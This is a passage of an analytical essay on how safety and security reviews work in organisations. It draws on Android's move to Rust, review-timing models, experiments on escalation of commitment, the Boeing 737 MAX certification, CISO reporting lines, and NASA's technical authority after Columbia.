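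The percentage fell partly because other flaws became more common. Memory-safety flaws dropped from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, and Google projected 36 for 2024. But the counts and percentages together imply that other flaws rose from about 70 in 2019 to about 150 in 2022. The total can still change a lot, and even a small share of a large total could be many flaws. Arghire (2026), in *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*, reported more fixes in one month than Android had needed in most of a year around 2022.

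Memory-safety flaws were worth removing because they were so dangerous. In 2022 they made up 36% of Android's vulnerabilities but 86% of the critical ones. The flaws in Java code are mostly logic errors, which a memory-safe language does not prevent but which are generally less severe.

### Why old code could stay

It may seem odd that the number of flaws fell so far when most of Android was still written in unsafe languages. Google's explanation is that most vulnerabilities are in new or recently changed code. Developers gradually find and fix the flaws in older code, so if they stop adding new ones, the total shrinks. In Google's model, the proportion of flaws left after $t$ years is

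$$e^{-t/\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the average time that a flaw survives. With an average of 2.5 years, code that is five years old has about 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code. Google also used the longer survival times that Alexopoulos and colleagues found in a study of open-source software in 2022, which make the difference 3.4 times.

The model depends on people continuing to look for flaws in the old code, because flaws do not disappear by themselves. Google acknowledged in 2022 that correlation does not prove causation. Over the same years it had introduced several new tools for detecting memory errors and had done more fuzzing (feeding a program unexpected inputs to see whether it fails). It argued that these could not account for the whole decline, because other projects that used the same tools had seen no comparable shift. That seems plausible, but Google was assessing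 its own policy. Rust alone does not explain the early part of the decline either. It accounted for only about 21% of the new code in C, C++ and Rust in the 2022 version of Android, and much of the other memory-safe code was in Java and Kotlin.

Android changed the design of new parts of the system, and the change took years to have its full effect. It went deeper than the changes that Facebook's Infer usually led to, but was much less drastic than a complete rewrite. In October 2024, Google credited its free fuzzing service with helping to find more than 8,800 vulnerabilities in 850 open-source projects, but said its main focus was now on preventing flaws. According to Google, methods that search for flaws usually need "constant pressure" to get teams to run them and fix what they find. Writing a component in Rust takes a different kind of decision. Once a team has made it, nobody has to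 persuade developers to act on each warning, because the program will not build until they have corrected the code.

Using Rust does not seem to have slowed development. Vander Stoep compared Rust and C++ changes of similar size by Android developers, many of whom write both languages. The Rust changes spent about 25% less time in code review than the C++ changes, and developers rolled back medium and large ones about a quarter as often. Some of this difference could be due to the kind of work, if developers tend to use Rust for new, self-contained components and C++ for old, complicated ones.

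Rust does not prevent every memory error. Operating systems have to do some things that the compiler can't verify, and developers put that code in blocks marked "unsafe", which make up about 4% of Android's Rust. In 2025 the team found a memory-safety flaw in unsafe Rust code in CrabbyAVIF, an image library, before it reached a public release. It was the first such flaw found in roughly 5 million lines of Rust, while Android's C and C++ code has historically had about 1,000 per million lines. The Rust code is newer, though, so people have had less time to find its flaws. An older protection would also have made the flaw crash the program instead of letting an attacker in, because Android's memory allocator surrounds large blocks of memory with areas that programs can't access.

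## Design reviews in engineering: research on timing and the Boeing 737 MAX

Facebook could run Infer on every change because each check took minutes of computer time. In mechanical or aerospace engineering, people have to stop their own design work to prepare for a design review, study the drawings and discuss them, so a team has to decide how often a review is worth the interruption.

### How often to review

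*Optimal Timing of Reviews in Concurrent Design for Manufacturability* (Ha and Porteus, 1995) presents a mathematical model of when to hold design reviews. Traditionally, one group of engineers nearly finishes designing a product before a second group works out how to manufacture it. In concurrent design, the two groups work at the same time and hold progress reviews along the way. Frequent reviews let the second group start early and reveal flaws before much other work depends on them, but each review takes time.

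A much simplified example shows the trade-off. Suppose that a project lasts 100 days and that two flaws arise at random times. Each review takes 4 days and finds every flaw present, and each day that a flaw has gone unnoticed adds a day of rework. With $n$ evenly spaced reviews, the last one at the end, the gap between reviews is $100/n$ days. A flaw waits half a gap on average, so the expected cost in days is

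$$C(n) = 2 \times \frac{100}{2n} + 4n = \frac{100}{n} + 4n$$

| Reviews | Rework (days) | Time in reviews (days) | Total (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4 | 104 |
| 2 | 50 | 8 | 58 |
| 4 | 25 | 16 | 41 |
| 5 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 6 | 17 | 24 | 41 |
| 10 | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| 25 | 4 | 100 | 104 |

Five reviews are best, but four or six are almost as good. Most of the benefit comes from the second review, which saves 46 days, while the fifth saves one day. Twenty-five reviews are as bad as a single review at the end. If a review took one day instead of four, the best number would be ten.

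More generally, with $k$ flaws, a project of $T$ days and reviews of $r$ days each, the best number of reviews is about $\sqrt{kT/2r}$. Shops use a similar formula to balance the cost of placing orders against the cost of storing goods. *Optimal Review Frequency Concurrent Engineering*, a Stanford working paper on nearly the same model, derives equal gaps between reviews and a similar formula in one case. In another case, each gap is a fixed multiple of the one before. Ha and Porteus found that when catching flaws is the main benefit, the gaps should vary only as much as the conditions affecting quality do. A team that expects its worst flaws in the first few weeks would therefore hold more of its reviews in that period.

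The best number of reviews depends heavily on how much rework each day of delay adds. A full day of rework per day of delay is plausible if everything built in the meantime rests on the flaw, as it might with a bad architecture. That rate is far too high for most of the defects in the 171 software projects, which took minutes to fix even when developers found them late. If each day of delay adds only a tenth of a day of rework, two reviews are best (13 days), and a single review at the end takes just one day more.

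Real reviews also miss flaws. If each review catches 60% of the flaws present, roughly the rate Boehm and Basili reported for peer reviews, a single final review leaves an average of 0.8 of the two flaws in the product. Five reviews leave about 0.26, assuming each has an independent chance of catching what the others missed, which is optimistic if the same people look at the same documents every time.

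### Why weak projects pass late gates

The example also assumes that the team fixes whatever a review finds. Many companies put a gate, a review that decides whether the project continues, before each stage of product development. In experiments, managers often continue a project even when the figures favour stopping, which is called escalation of commitment. The projects in these experiments were commercial failures and weren't dangerous, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about safety reviews.

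In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997) tested how senior executives handled a new product that did badly after launch. Between 45% and 100% of them kept the product going, depending on the experimental condition. When the researchers gave the later financial figures to 20 academic experts, all 20 chose to stop the product.

One explanation is that people defend decisions they are responsible for. Another is that they form a good opinion of the product early and interpret later bad news in light of it. *Stuck in the Past* (Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin, 2006) reports an experiment designed to separate the two. Participants, who were business students and mid-level managers, read about a company that could spend $2.5 million to launch an improved valve for trucks. One group made the launch decision and would probably be promoted if the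 valve succeeded. The other group only gave the boss anonymous opinions and, in the scenario, then worked on something else for two years. Both groups then learned that the valve had a production problem nobody could correct, and that selling the equipment would bring in more than continuing was expected to earn.

Of the 130 participants whose answers the researchers used, 68 (52%) continued. People who started with a higher opinion of the valve later judged its market share and market growth more favourably, by more than the evidence justified. They also came to give less weight to factors with disappointing results. Biyalogorsky and colleagues concluded that early beliefs drove people to continue, and that involvement in the first decision was not necessary for this to happen.

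The evidence against an effect of involvement is weaker than that conclusion suggests. Involvement roughly doubled the odds of continuing before the researchers took beliefs into account, and the estimate was almost the same afterwards, though no longer statistically significant (p = 0.12). A study of this size could easily miss a real effect. The less involved group had also studied the product and formed an opinion of it, so the experiment did not test people who were new to the project.

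Schmidt's dissertation, *Escalation of Commitment in the New Product Development Process* (1996), followed decisions across several gates. He gave 285 businesspeople a hypothetical project to develop a car sensor. The sensor had to win 30% of the market and make a profit. At the first gate, the forecast was a 28% share and $2.2 million in annual profit. At the second, it was 24% and $0.7 million, and the next stage would cost $12 million. By the third gate, the sensor was on sale, with a 19% share and a loss of $1.5 million a year.

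About 77% of participants continued at the first gate and 36% at the second. Those who had personally chosen which sensor to develop were more likely to continue at the first gate (84% against 69%), but the difference at the second gate was not significant. Describing the sensor as highly innovative raised the rate from 72% to 82% at the first gate and from 30% to 43% at the second. *Are Really New Product Development Projects Harder to Shut Down?* (Schmidt and Calantone, 1998) reported an experiment with managers that also compared an innovative product with a minor improvement, with the same worsening results for both.

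Schmidt's participants became less committed as the project went on, which counts against the idea that people get more stubborn towards the end. But the news got worse at every gate, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of time. Continuing at the first gate was not obviously a mistake, since the product was still expected to make money. The approvals at the second gate are stronger evidence of a mistake, because a third of the participants approved a $12 million stage that would take about 17 years of forecast profit to pay for.

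*Stage-Gate Escalation* (Klingebiel and Esser, 2020) describes a further problem at a real company, the former phone maker Sony Ericsson. Early in a project, so much was uncertain that nobody could show that a business case was wrong. Later, evidence was easier to get, but people were focused on finishing the project and less interested in updating the case. When they did revise it downward, the extra attention this drew from the organisation seemed to make cancellation less likely. Early safety reviewers may face the same difficulty, because there is the least evidence against a design when it is easiest to change.

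### Stopping rules and new decision-makers

Boulding, Morgan and Staelin found little benefit from having managers decide for themselves, in advance, what result would end the project, or from giving them better information. According to Biyalogorsky and colleagues, some managers ignored the rule they had set.

A rule set by somebody else can backfire too. In *The goal is attainable*, Liang (2021) gave 128 business students a version of the valve case. Half learned that the valve must keep at least 25% of the market. All then learned that its share had fallen to 23.75%. Of those with the rule, 72.6% continued, compared with 50.8% of those without it. Liang argues that the rule gave people a nearer target, and that just missing 25% felt better than missing the original, higher goal by a lot. In a second experiment, with a minimum of 10% and a result of 9.5%, the difference was in the same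 direction but less certain (60% compared with 43%).

Giving the decision to someone new worked better, but only when there was no rule. Among students without a rule, 66.7% of those responsible for the launch continued, compared with 35.5% of those who took over the decision later. With the rule, the figures were 76.7% and 68.8%, not a significant difference.

The experiment suggests that a company shouldn't let a project's own managers decide whether a result just short of the limit is close enough. The results are not a good argument against thresholds in safety policies, because the experiment covered only near misses and Liang's rule was advisory in practice. It said the share "must" reach 25%, but nobody stopped the students from breaking it.

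Outside advice may also help. In *What Keeps Managers Away from a Losing Course of Action?*, Behrens and Ernst (2014) studied 137 research and development managers and found that visual decision aids and advice from consultants made them less likely to continue. Biyalogorsky and colleagues recommend leaving the decision to someone with no prior beliefs about the project. They cite a study of commercial lending in which changing the decision-maker reduced escalation without eliminating it. However, a newcomer knows less about the design than reviewers who have followed it from the start, though those reviewers may have come to believe in it.

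### The first safety assessment of MCAS

The Boeing 737 MAX, an updated version of a 1960s airliner, had several reviews well before it carried passengers. Two of the planes crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020). Investigators found that flight-control software had contributed to both.

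The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. In some manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up, which made the controls feel lighter than regulations allow. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal part of the tail to bring the nose down. In the first design, MCAS acted only in unusual, steep turns at high speed. It needed to detect both a steep angle between the wing and the oncoming air and a strong turning force, and it could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees.

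Boeing rated an accidental activation of MCAS in normal flight as a "major" hazard, two levels below "catastrophic", because it expected pilots to notice within seconds and correct for it. That rating allowed Boeing to have MCAS rely on a single angle-of-attack sensor.

This assessment had weaknesses from the start. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had simulated the tail movement but not the sensor failure that could cause it. The test pilots therefore didn't have to deal with the other alarms a faulty sensor would set off. The House committee's final report (2020) describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing had this evidence early but did not change the design in response.

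### The software becomes stronger

In early 2016, flight tests showed that the MAX also handled poorly at low speed when it was close to stalling, so Boeing extended MCAS. The new version no longer needed to detect a strong turning force to activate, and it could move the tail by 2.5 degrees at a time, about four times as far as before. If a pilot corrected the movement but the sensor still gave a wrong reading, MCAS could start again five seconds later. One broken sensor could now cause MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly just after take-off.

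Boeing kept MCAS's original hazard rating after changing the system. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), in which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA worked with nine foreign aviation authorities, found that Boeing had not updated the documents it submitted for certification to reflect the changes. The rating might have been defensible for a system that moved the tail by 0.6 degrees in a rare manoeuvre, but it no longer applied to the system Boeing was going to sell.

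An early review therefore protects people only if later changes reopen it. Reviewers could make this easier by listing the facts their approval depends on, which for MCAS would have included the 0.6-degree limit, the two signals and the pilots' reaction time. An engineer who wanted to change any of these would then have to go back to the reviewers. Without such a list, someone has to notice that a change made to improve handling also affects a safety document written years before. Retesting AI models after further training similarly reopens the earlier review.

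### Who knew about the change

The FAA missed the flaws during certification in 2015 and 2016, Gates (2021) reported in the Seattle Times article *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight*. The agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*. FAA flight-test staff knew that the software had become stronger, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training told the inspector general's investigators that they did not know.

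Communication inside Boeing was poor as well. In March 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA's training officials to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. They agreed, believing that MCAS would operate only far outside normal flight. His messages suggest that he learned about the low-speed version only that November, while flying a simulator. Boeing admitted in a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had then deceived the training officials about this version. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022. Most airline pilots first heard of MCAS after the first crash.

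The inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. The FAA's guidance did not adequately cover new technology in existing aircraft types, and Boeing had presented MCAS as an addition to a system already on older 737s. FAA engineers concentrated on parts of the MAX that looked riskier, such as the engines and landing gear.

### What the FAA delegated to Boeing

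US law allows the FAA to delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees. Boeing's unit for this work had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office overseeing the company had 47, according to World of Aviation. The FAA kept about two-thirds of the certification plans at the start of the MAX programme, but by the time it approved the aircraft, it had handed nearly nine in ten to Boeing's unit.

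Delegation has an advantage, since Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft far better than the FAA did. But the employees who acted for the FAA still depended on Boeing for their pay and promotion. In Boeing's 2016 survey, which the House committee later published, 39% of respondents said they had experienced potential "undue pressure", and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it. In 2021, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General was still unsure whether the FAA's oversight could identify serious safety problems in the Boeing unit. The FAA accepted all 14 of its recommendations.

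### Schedule and pilot training

Boeing launched the MAX in 2011 to compete with a more efficient Airbus that was already selling well. Boeing promised airlines that pilots who could fly the previous 737 would need only a short computer course, not simulator training. It agreed in its contract with Southwest Airlines to discount each aircraft by $1 million if the FAA required simulator training.

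This promise made some safety improvements harder to adopt. Notes from a 2013 Boeing meeting record a concern that describing MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification work and training, and a recommendation to treat it as part of the existing system. An engineer later complained internally that managers had rejected a backup way of calculating airspeed, partly because of its cost and possible effect on training. The engineer thought this system might have helped detect a faulty sensor, though it is uncertain whether it would have prevented the crashes. The complaint illustrates how a sales commitment made in 2011 could limit a reviewer's choices years later. Reviewing MCAS sooner would not have removed that commitment unless the review came before Boeing made it.

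### Between the crashes and after them

After the first crash, Boeing began working on a software fix, and the FAA told airlines to remind pilots how to stop unwanted tail movements. In December 2018, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency had the authority to ground the aircraft immediately, but it let airlines keep flying it while Boeing worked on the fix, and the second crash happened three months after the estimate.

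The worldwide grounding that followed lasted 20 months, NBC Bay Area reported. The central change was not very large. MCAS now compares two sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and can't move the tail further than the pilot can counteract. Pilots also have to train in a simulator. Fixing the software late may not have been much harder than fixing it early, similar to what Menzies and colleagues found for ordinary defects. The delay was disastrous because the planes carried passengers in the meantime, which estimates of rework don't include.

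During the grounding, no MAX could fly in the United States without the FAA's approval, which gave the agency as much leverage as a reviewer could have. Even so, the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The FAA said the committee's report contained unsubstantiated allegations. If the committee was right, a company can improperly influence a reviewer's tests even when the reviewer has the power to block its product.

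### The new reporting lines

Before the crashes, Boeing's engineers reported mainly to the business managers responsible for each aircraft, who also had to meet the schedule and the budget. In September 2019 Boeing announced that engineers throughout the company would report to the chief engineer, who reported to the chief executive. It also created a safety organisation under the chief engineer to investigate employees' concerns, including those about undue pressure. The aim was similar to that of NASA's independent technical authority, which separates technical approval from project management.

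Congress then ordered an outside review, and the FAA appointed a group of experts to conduct it. In February 2024 the group published 27 findings and 53 recommendations. It found a gap between what Boeing's senior managers said about safety and what employees experienced, and it found that many employees were unsure how to report a concern. A month earlier, a fuselage panel had blown out of a MAX in flight because workers had not put back four bolts. That was a manufacturing failure, so it is not evidence about how well the new reporting lines work for design.

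The panel's findings on Boeing's delegated unit are more relevant. Boeing had reorganised its management, and the panel thought this had reduced the opportunities to interfere with employees who acted for the FAA. But managers could still retaliate against them through salaries and the rankings that help decide who is laid off.

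## Who reviewers report to: security chiefs, Microsoft and NASA

The Boeing employees who acted for the FAA were paid by the company whose aircraft they were checking. Chief information security officers (CISOs), the executives who protect an organisation's computers and data, are often in a similar position. Most report to the head of IT, usually called the chief information officer (CIO), and part of their job is to tell the IT department to delay or change its projects. People in the field have argued for years about whether CISOs should report to the chief executive or the board instead. There is some data on this because companies have tried both arrangements and researchers can count the breaches.

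### Arguments for and against moving security out of IT

In CSO Online's *It's time to rethink CISO reporting lines* (2026), Zach Lewis, the CISO of a university in St. Louis, described a conflict between the CIO, who has to keep systems available, and the CISO, who needs to take them down to install security fixes. A CIO whose bonus depends on availability has a reason to refuse the downtime. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an industry analyst, was more worried that a CISO's warnings reach top management through the CIO, who may tone them down to suit a project's schedule, even without bad intent.

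On the other side, Flavio Villanustre, CISO of LexisNexis Risk Solutions, thought that putting security under the general counsel or the finance chief could damage its cooperation with IT, which carries out most of the fixes. IANS's *What is the Ideal CISO Reporting Structure?* (2025) mentions that a CISO who stays in IT benefits from a department that is used to large budgets and has people to manage them, which a CISO in the legal department might not have.

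Some of the argument is about timing. Andy Ellis, a former security chief at the internet company Akamai, says in *Why CISOs should report to the CEO—and not the CIO* (Kell, 2024) that a CISO who works directly with the chief executive can help plan a new venture instead of fixing its problems afterwards. Aaron Painter, who runs a security company, told CSO Online that the organisation chart matters much less than whether CISOs are "brought in early, listened to, and empowered to shape how the business operates". That is hard to disagree with, but it combines early access with power, so it doesn't help a company decide which to provide first. It also doesn't address what happens when a new chief executive stops listening.

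### Where security chiefs report now

In the 2026 survey by IANS and the recruitment firm Artico Search, 64% of CISOs reported to an IT executive and 11% to the chief executive. The survey covered 662 CISOs, according to MSSP Alert. Computer Weekly's *CISOs boost board presence by 77% over two years* reports a much higher share under the chief executive. In a mid-2024 survey of 500 security chiefs in ten countries, by the software company Splunk and Oxford Economics, 82% said they reported directly to the chief executive, up from 47% in 2023.

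Companies are unlikely to have reorganised that quickly. A different mix of respondents could explain the jump, or some people may have counted regular briefings as reporting. Company filings are probably more reliable than either survey. An analysis of US public companies' annual reports in the newsletter Material Incidents found that nearly 40% of CISOs reported to a CIO. Another 31% reported to a chief executive, chief risk officer or chief technology officer, so the share reporting to the chief executive must be well below 82%.

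There is also little sign that security chiefs are moving out of IT over the long term. Help Net Security's *Information security governance practices are maturing* reported that, in a survey by the research firm Gartner, 38% of organisations had their most senior security person outside IT. Gartner surveyed 964 respondents in early 2015, according to EC MEA's *Growing Trend for Establishing Primary Security Function Outside of IT*. The equivalent figure in the 2026 IANS survey is 36%.

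### The "46% higher losses" figure

Advocates of moving the chief information security officer (CISO) out from under the chief information officer (CIO) often cite two figures from a 2014 survey of more than 9,000 people by the accounting firm PwC and the magazines CSO and CIO. Companies where the CISO reported to the CIO had 14% more downtime from security incidents and 46% higher financial losses than companies where the CISO reported to the chief executive. Both figures appear in CSO Online's *Maybe it really does matter who the CISO reports to* (2014), a column about the retailer Target's decision to have its new CISO report to the CIO after a massive breach.

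The column compares the two groups without adjusting for company size, which could easily account for the difference. Large companies have more to lose, and their CISOs are less likely to report to the chief executive. According to IANS, 35% of CISOs with executive rank report to the chief executive in organisations with revenues up to $1 billion, compared with 12% in larger ones. Smaller companies would therefore tend to have both direct reporting and lower losses, even if the reporting line had no effect.

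Forrester's *Five Reasons Why CISOs Should Report To CEOs* has a similar weakness. In its survey, 19% of respondents whose CISO reported to the chief executive or board estimated that they had experienced three to five breaches, compared with 29% of those whose CISO reported to IT. These are respondents' own estimates, and the article gives only that one range, so it is unclear which group had more breaches in total. The lower figure also doesn't confirm, as Forrester claims, that companies hadn't moved their CISO because of a recent major breach, since a company could have had one very serious breach and fallen outside the range.

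### What researchers found about breaches

Few peer-reviewed studies examine the CISO's reporting line. The most relevant is *The influence of a good relationship between the internal audit and information security functions* (Steinbart, Raschke and colleagues, 2018). It found that security teams had a better relationship with the company's internal auditors when the CISO was independent of IT. A better relationship was in turn associated with more reported control weaknesses and more detected security incidents, including incidents detected before they caused serious harm. These companies would look worse on a simple count of incidents, even though a reviewer's job is to find problems early.

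Kwon, Rees and Wang's *Information Risk Management and IT Executives' Structural Status in a Top Management Team* compared companies with and without an IT executive in the top management team. It started from 577 reported breaches between 2003 and 2008, 232 of them at public companies. The model's coefficient was −0.366, so the odds of a breach were about 31% lower with such an executive ($e^{-0.366} \approx 0.69$). The standard error was 0.215, so a 95% interval runs from less than half the odds to slightly higher odds. The later journal version, Kwon, Ulmer and Wang's *The association between top management involvement and compensation and information security breaches*, also found a negative association. The study suggests that technical knowledge at the top may help, but it doesn't show who should supervise the CISO, because it is about IT executives, who are often the people CISOs want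 to stop reporting to.

However, in *The Relationship between Board-Level Technology Committees and Reported Security Breaches*, Higgs, Pinsker and colleagues (2016) found that companies whose boards had a technology committee were more likely to report a breach in a given year. The study covered breaches reported from 2005 to 2014. The association held mainly for new committees and weakened as they became established.

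One explanation is better detection. A company that never notices a breach can't report it, so it looks safe in the data. *Identifying Data Breaches Timely* (Xu, Liu and Li, 2023) reports preliminary results that companies with technology committees discovered breaches faster. Detection may also explain some of the conflicting results about chief executives. *Do the Roles of the CEO and CFO Differ when it comes to Data Security Breaches?* (Haislip, Lim and Pinsker) found that S&P 1500 companies whose chief executives had IT expertise were more likely to detect and report breaches between 2005 and 2013. A later paper by the same researchers, *The Impact of Executives' IT Expertise on Reported Data Security Breaches*, covered 2005 to 2017 and instead linked such expertise to fewer reported breaches. *The Influence of CEO and Board Information Technology Expertise* (Li, Krause and Withers, 2026)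 also linked it to fewer breaches, but mainly in the larger of the Fortune 500 companies studied.

The other explanation is that breaches cause reorganisations. *The role of the chief information security officer in the management of IT security* (Karanja, 2017) examined US companies breached between 2009 and 2015 and found that some responded by reorganising security and hiring a CISO. *The Chief Information Security Officer* (Karanja and Rosso, 2017) found that CISOs in newly created posts tended to report to the chief executive, while those who took over an existing post tended to report to the CIO. Together, these results mean that some companies have a direct line to the chief executive because they had a breach. A researcher who compared reporting lines with past breaches could therefore conclude that the direct line was harmful even if it was not.

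Comparing each company with its own past can create the opposite error. Frank's doctoral dissertation, *Board technology expertise and data breaches*, used 70,606 yearly company records from 2004 to 2021, with 1,080 breaches. In ordinary comparisons between companies, most kinds of board oversight were associated with more breaches. When Frank controlled for each company's permanent characteristics, cybersecurity committees were associated with fewer breaches.

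Suppose 100 companies each have a breach in the fifth year of a ten-year period, then immediately set up a committee that does nothing to prevent another. Breaches appear in about 1.5% of the records in Frank's data. At that rate, the companies would have seven or eight breaches in the next five years, after at least 100 in the first five, so the committees would seem to have prevented more than 90% of breaches. Frank thinks companies often do create these committees in response to incidents, so some of the apparent benefit could come from this timing.

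None of this research gives a good estimate of what would happen if a company changed who its CISO reports to. The evidence that independence helps people find problems is somewhat better than the evidence that it prevents breaches, but it comes mostly from one study.

### Equifax: independence without control

In 2017 attackers stole the personal data of 148 million Americans from Equifax, a credit reporting company, through a known flaw in open-source software that Equifax had failed to patch. At the time, Equifax's security chief reported to the chief legal officer instead of the chief information officer (CIO). KrebsOnSecurity (2018) quotes Lance Spitzner of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, as saying that Equifax had moved the role because an earlier security chief and CIO could not work together. The arrangement stayed in place after both had left those jobs.

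After a 14-month investigation, the Republican staff of the House Oversight Committee blamed this split for part of the failure. According to Crowell & Moring's *Lessons From the House Report on the Equifax Breach* (2018), the security team wrote the rules, but the security chief had no direct authority over the IT staff who had to carry them out. The patching policy worked "on the honor system". Equifax had also refused several requests to fund a complete list of its IT systems, so nobody knew for certain which ones needed the patch. After the breach, Equifax had its security chief report to the chief executive.

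Equifax's security chief reported to a lawyer rather than the CIO, and so was formally independent of IT, as many reformers want. This independence made little difference because the chief could not make anyone install a patch. One company is not enough evidence that reporting to a lawyer is worse than reporting to a CIO, and Equifax had many other problems, including an expired certificate that had left a monitoring system useless for 19 months.

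### Microsoft: security officers inside the product groups

Microsoft tried to avoid this kind of separation. In the summer of 2023, hackers linked to China stole 60,000 emails from the US State Department through Microsoft's systems. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated major incidents, concluded in 2024 that the attack was preventable. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the panel blamed a company culture that put releasing products ahead of security. According to GeekWire, the panel called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate".

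Microsoft then appointed 13 deputy CISOs, each responsible for an area such as its cloud service Azure, AI or gaming. They form a council under the company's CISO. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2024) explains that senior leaders review security progress weekly and that the board gets an update quarterly. Every employee's performance review now covers security, and part of senior leaders' pay depends on security too.

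A deputy who works with an engineering group can hear about a design while it is still a plan, which the security chief at Equifax was badly placed to do. The pay rule gives the product's own managers a reason to accept a delay, so the deputy has less need to overrule them. The strength of that reason depends on how much of their pay is at stake and who measures the result. Kwon and colleagues found that higher pay for IT executives was associated with fewer breaches, more strongly for salaries than for incentive pay. That is a reason for some caution about bonuses, although their data cover IT executives and not the managers of products.

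The 2024 announcement does not give the deputies a right to stop a release or specify who decides their pay. If the head of the product group decides it, a deputy may be in much the same position as a CISO who reports to a CIO.

Most later assessments come from Microsoft itself. *Securing our future* (2025) lists three more deputy CISO functions, login protection against phishing for 99.6% of employees and devices, and a nine-point improvement since early 2024 in how Microsoft's engineers feel about security. These are signs of real effort, but Microsoft chose the measures, and they don't show whether deputies changed any product that managers wanted to release. The review board could not follow up because the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025.

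In February 2026, Microsoft replaced Charlie Bell, the executive who had led the reforms, with Hayete Gallot. Uren (2026), in *Microsoft Forgoes Its Secure Future*, inferred from this change that the company now cared more about selling security products than about making its products secure. Bell moved to a job overseeing engineering quality, and both he and Gallot report to the chief executive, according to Ticong (2026) in *Microsoft Overhauls Security Leadership as AI Expands Enterprise Attack Surface*. Gallot later replaced several of the security executives who had worked under Bell, according to People Matters' *Microsoft replaces security leaders weeks after announcing 4,800 layoffs*. Even if Uren is wrong about the motive, the deputies' influence depends heavily on the chief executive's continued support.

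### NASA: control over exceptions to the rules

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the left wing. NASA required that the tank not shed debris that could endanger the shuttle, yet foam had come off on more than 80% of the flights for which photographs existed. Because the shuttle kept returning safely, managers came to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. After a large piece came off in October 2002, they asked for an analysis but let two more flights go ahead before it was finished, the second of which was Columbia's final flight. During that flight, engineers asked for pictures of the wing from orbit or from the ground, but managers did not pursue the requests.

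The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported in August 2003 that the shuttle programme controlled its own schedule, budget and technical requirements, and could grant waivers, which are formal permissions to fly without meeting a requirement. The shuttle had 4,222 components whose failure could destroy it and kill the crew, and 3,233 of them had waivers. NASA had left more than a third of those waivers unreviewed for ten years. The safety staff who might have objected depended on the programme for much of their funding.

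After the Challenger accident in 1986, a presidential commission recommended that NASA create a safety office with direct authority throughout the agency. NASA created an office at headquarters, but the Columbia board found that the office had never had that authority over safety staff at the individual space centres.

The board therefore recommended an independent technical authority, funded directly by NASA headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. Only this authority could waive technical requirements. It would also analyse hazards throughout the shuttle's life, decide which events counted as anomalies, and independently verify that the shuttle was ready to launch. One of the board's models was the US Navy's submarine safety programme, where the people who build submarines can't exempt themselves from the safety requirements.

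NASA first gave the authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to specialists for particular systems and fields. *Risk Analysis of NASA Independent Technical Authority* (2005), by Nancy Leveson and colleagues at MIT, simulated how this arrangement might develop. In some runs, early successes gave the specialists credibility, which attracted good people and led to further successes. In others, the specialists lost influence and the risk of an accident rose. Waivers were a poor warning sign because they accumulated only after the risk was already high. The results depend on the simulation's assumptions, but they give reason to doubt that a good reporting structure is enough to keep reviewers influential.

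A new administrator, Michael Griffin, replaced this arrangement in 2006. Technical authority now runs through the engineering, safety and medical staff at each centre, separately from project managers. NASA uses funds from outside the project to pay the people who hold this authority. If they disagree with a project manager, either side can appeal up both chains of command, as far as the administrator. The manager may continue at their own risk in the meantime but must inform the next level. This is weaker than the board's proposal because the people with technical authority work for centres that also want their projects to succeed, and because work can continue during an appeal.

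The system was tested in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had redesigned some of the foam on its tank. Griffin decided to launch anyway. The two officials recorded their objection but did not appeal further, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned safely, but that doesn't prove Griffin was right, just as earlier safe landings hadn't proved that foam was harmless. Still, the objection reached the person who could stop the launch, and he had to overrule it openly, whereas the engineers' worries about the wing in 2003 had not got that far.

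### Four sources of leverage

A reviewer can get leverage from four things, which people often fail to distinguish when they argue about reporting lines. Access to early plans lets a reviewer object before other work depends on a decision. An independent budget and career make objecting safer. Authority to refuse means the project cannot go ahead without the reviewer's approval. A route of appeal takes a disagreement to somebody above the project's managers.

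| Design | Early plans | Independent budget and career | Authority to refuse | Route of appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISO under the CIO | For IT projects, often | No | Rarely | Weak if it runs through the CIO |
| CISO under the chief executive | If invited | Independent of IT | Rarely | Direct |
| Microsoft's deputy CISOs | Yes | Uncertain | Not announced | Council and senior leaders |
| Columbia board's proposal | Yes | Yes | Yes, over waivers | Not the main safeguard |
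| NASA since 2006 | Yes | Mostly | Over waivers, unless a superior overrules it | Up to the administrator |

Having a CISO report to the chief executive mainly gives the CISO a better route of appeal. It does not usually give the CISO a veto, and IANS tells CISOs that business leaders decide whether to accept a risk. That may be reasonable for ordinary business risks, where too much security can also be a mistake, but it is less reasonable when the people who accept the risk are not the ones who would be harmed.

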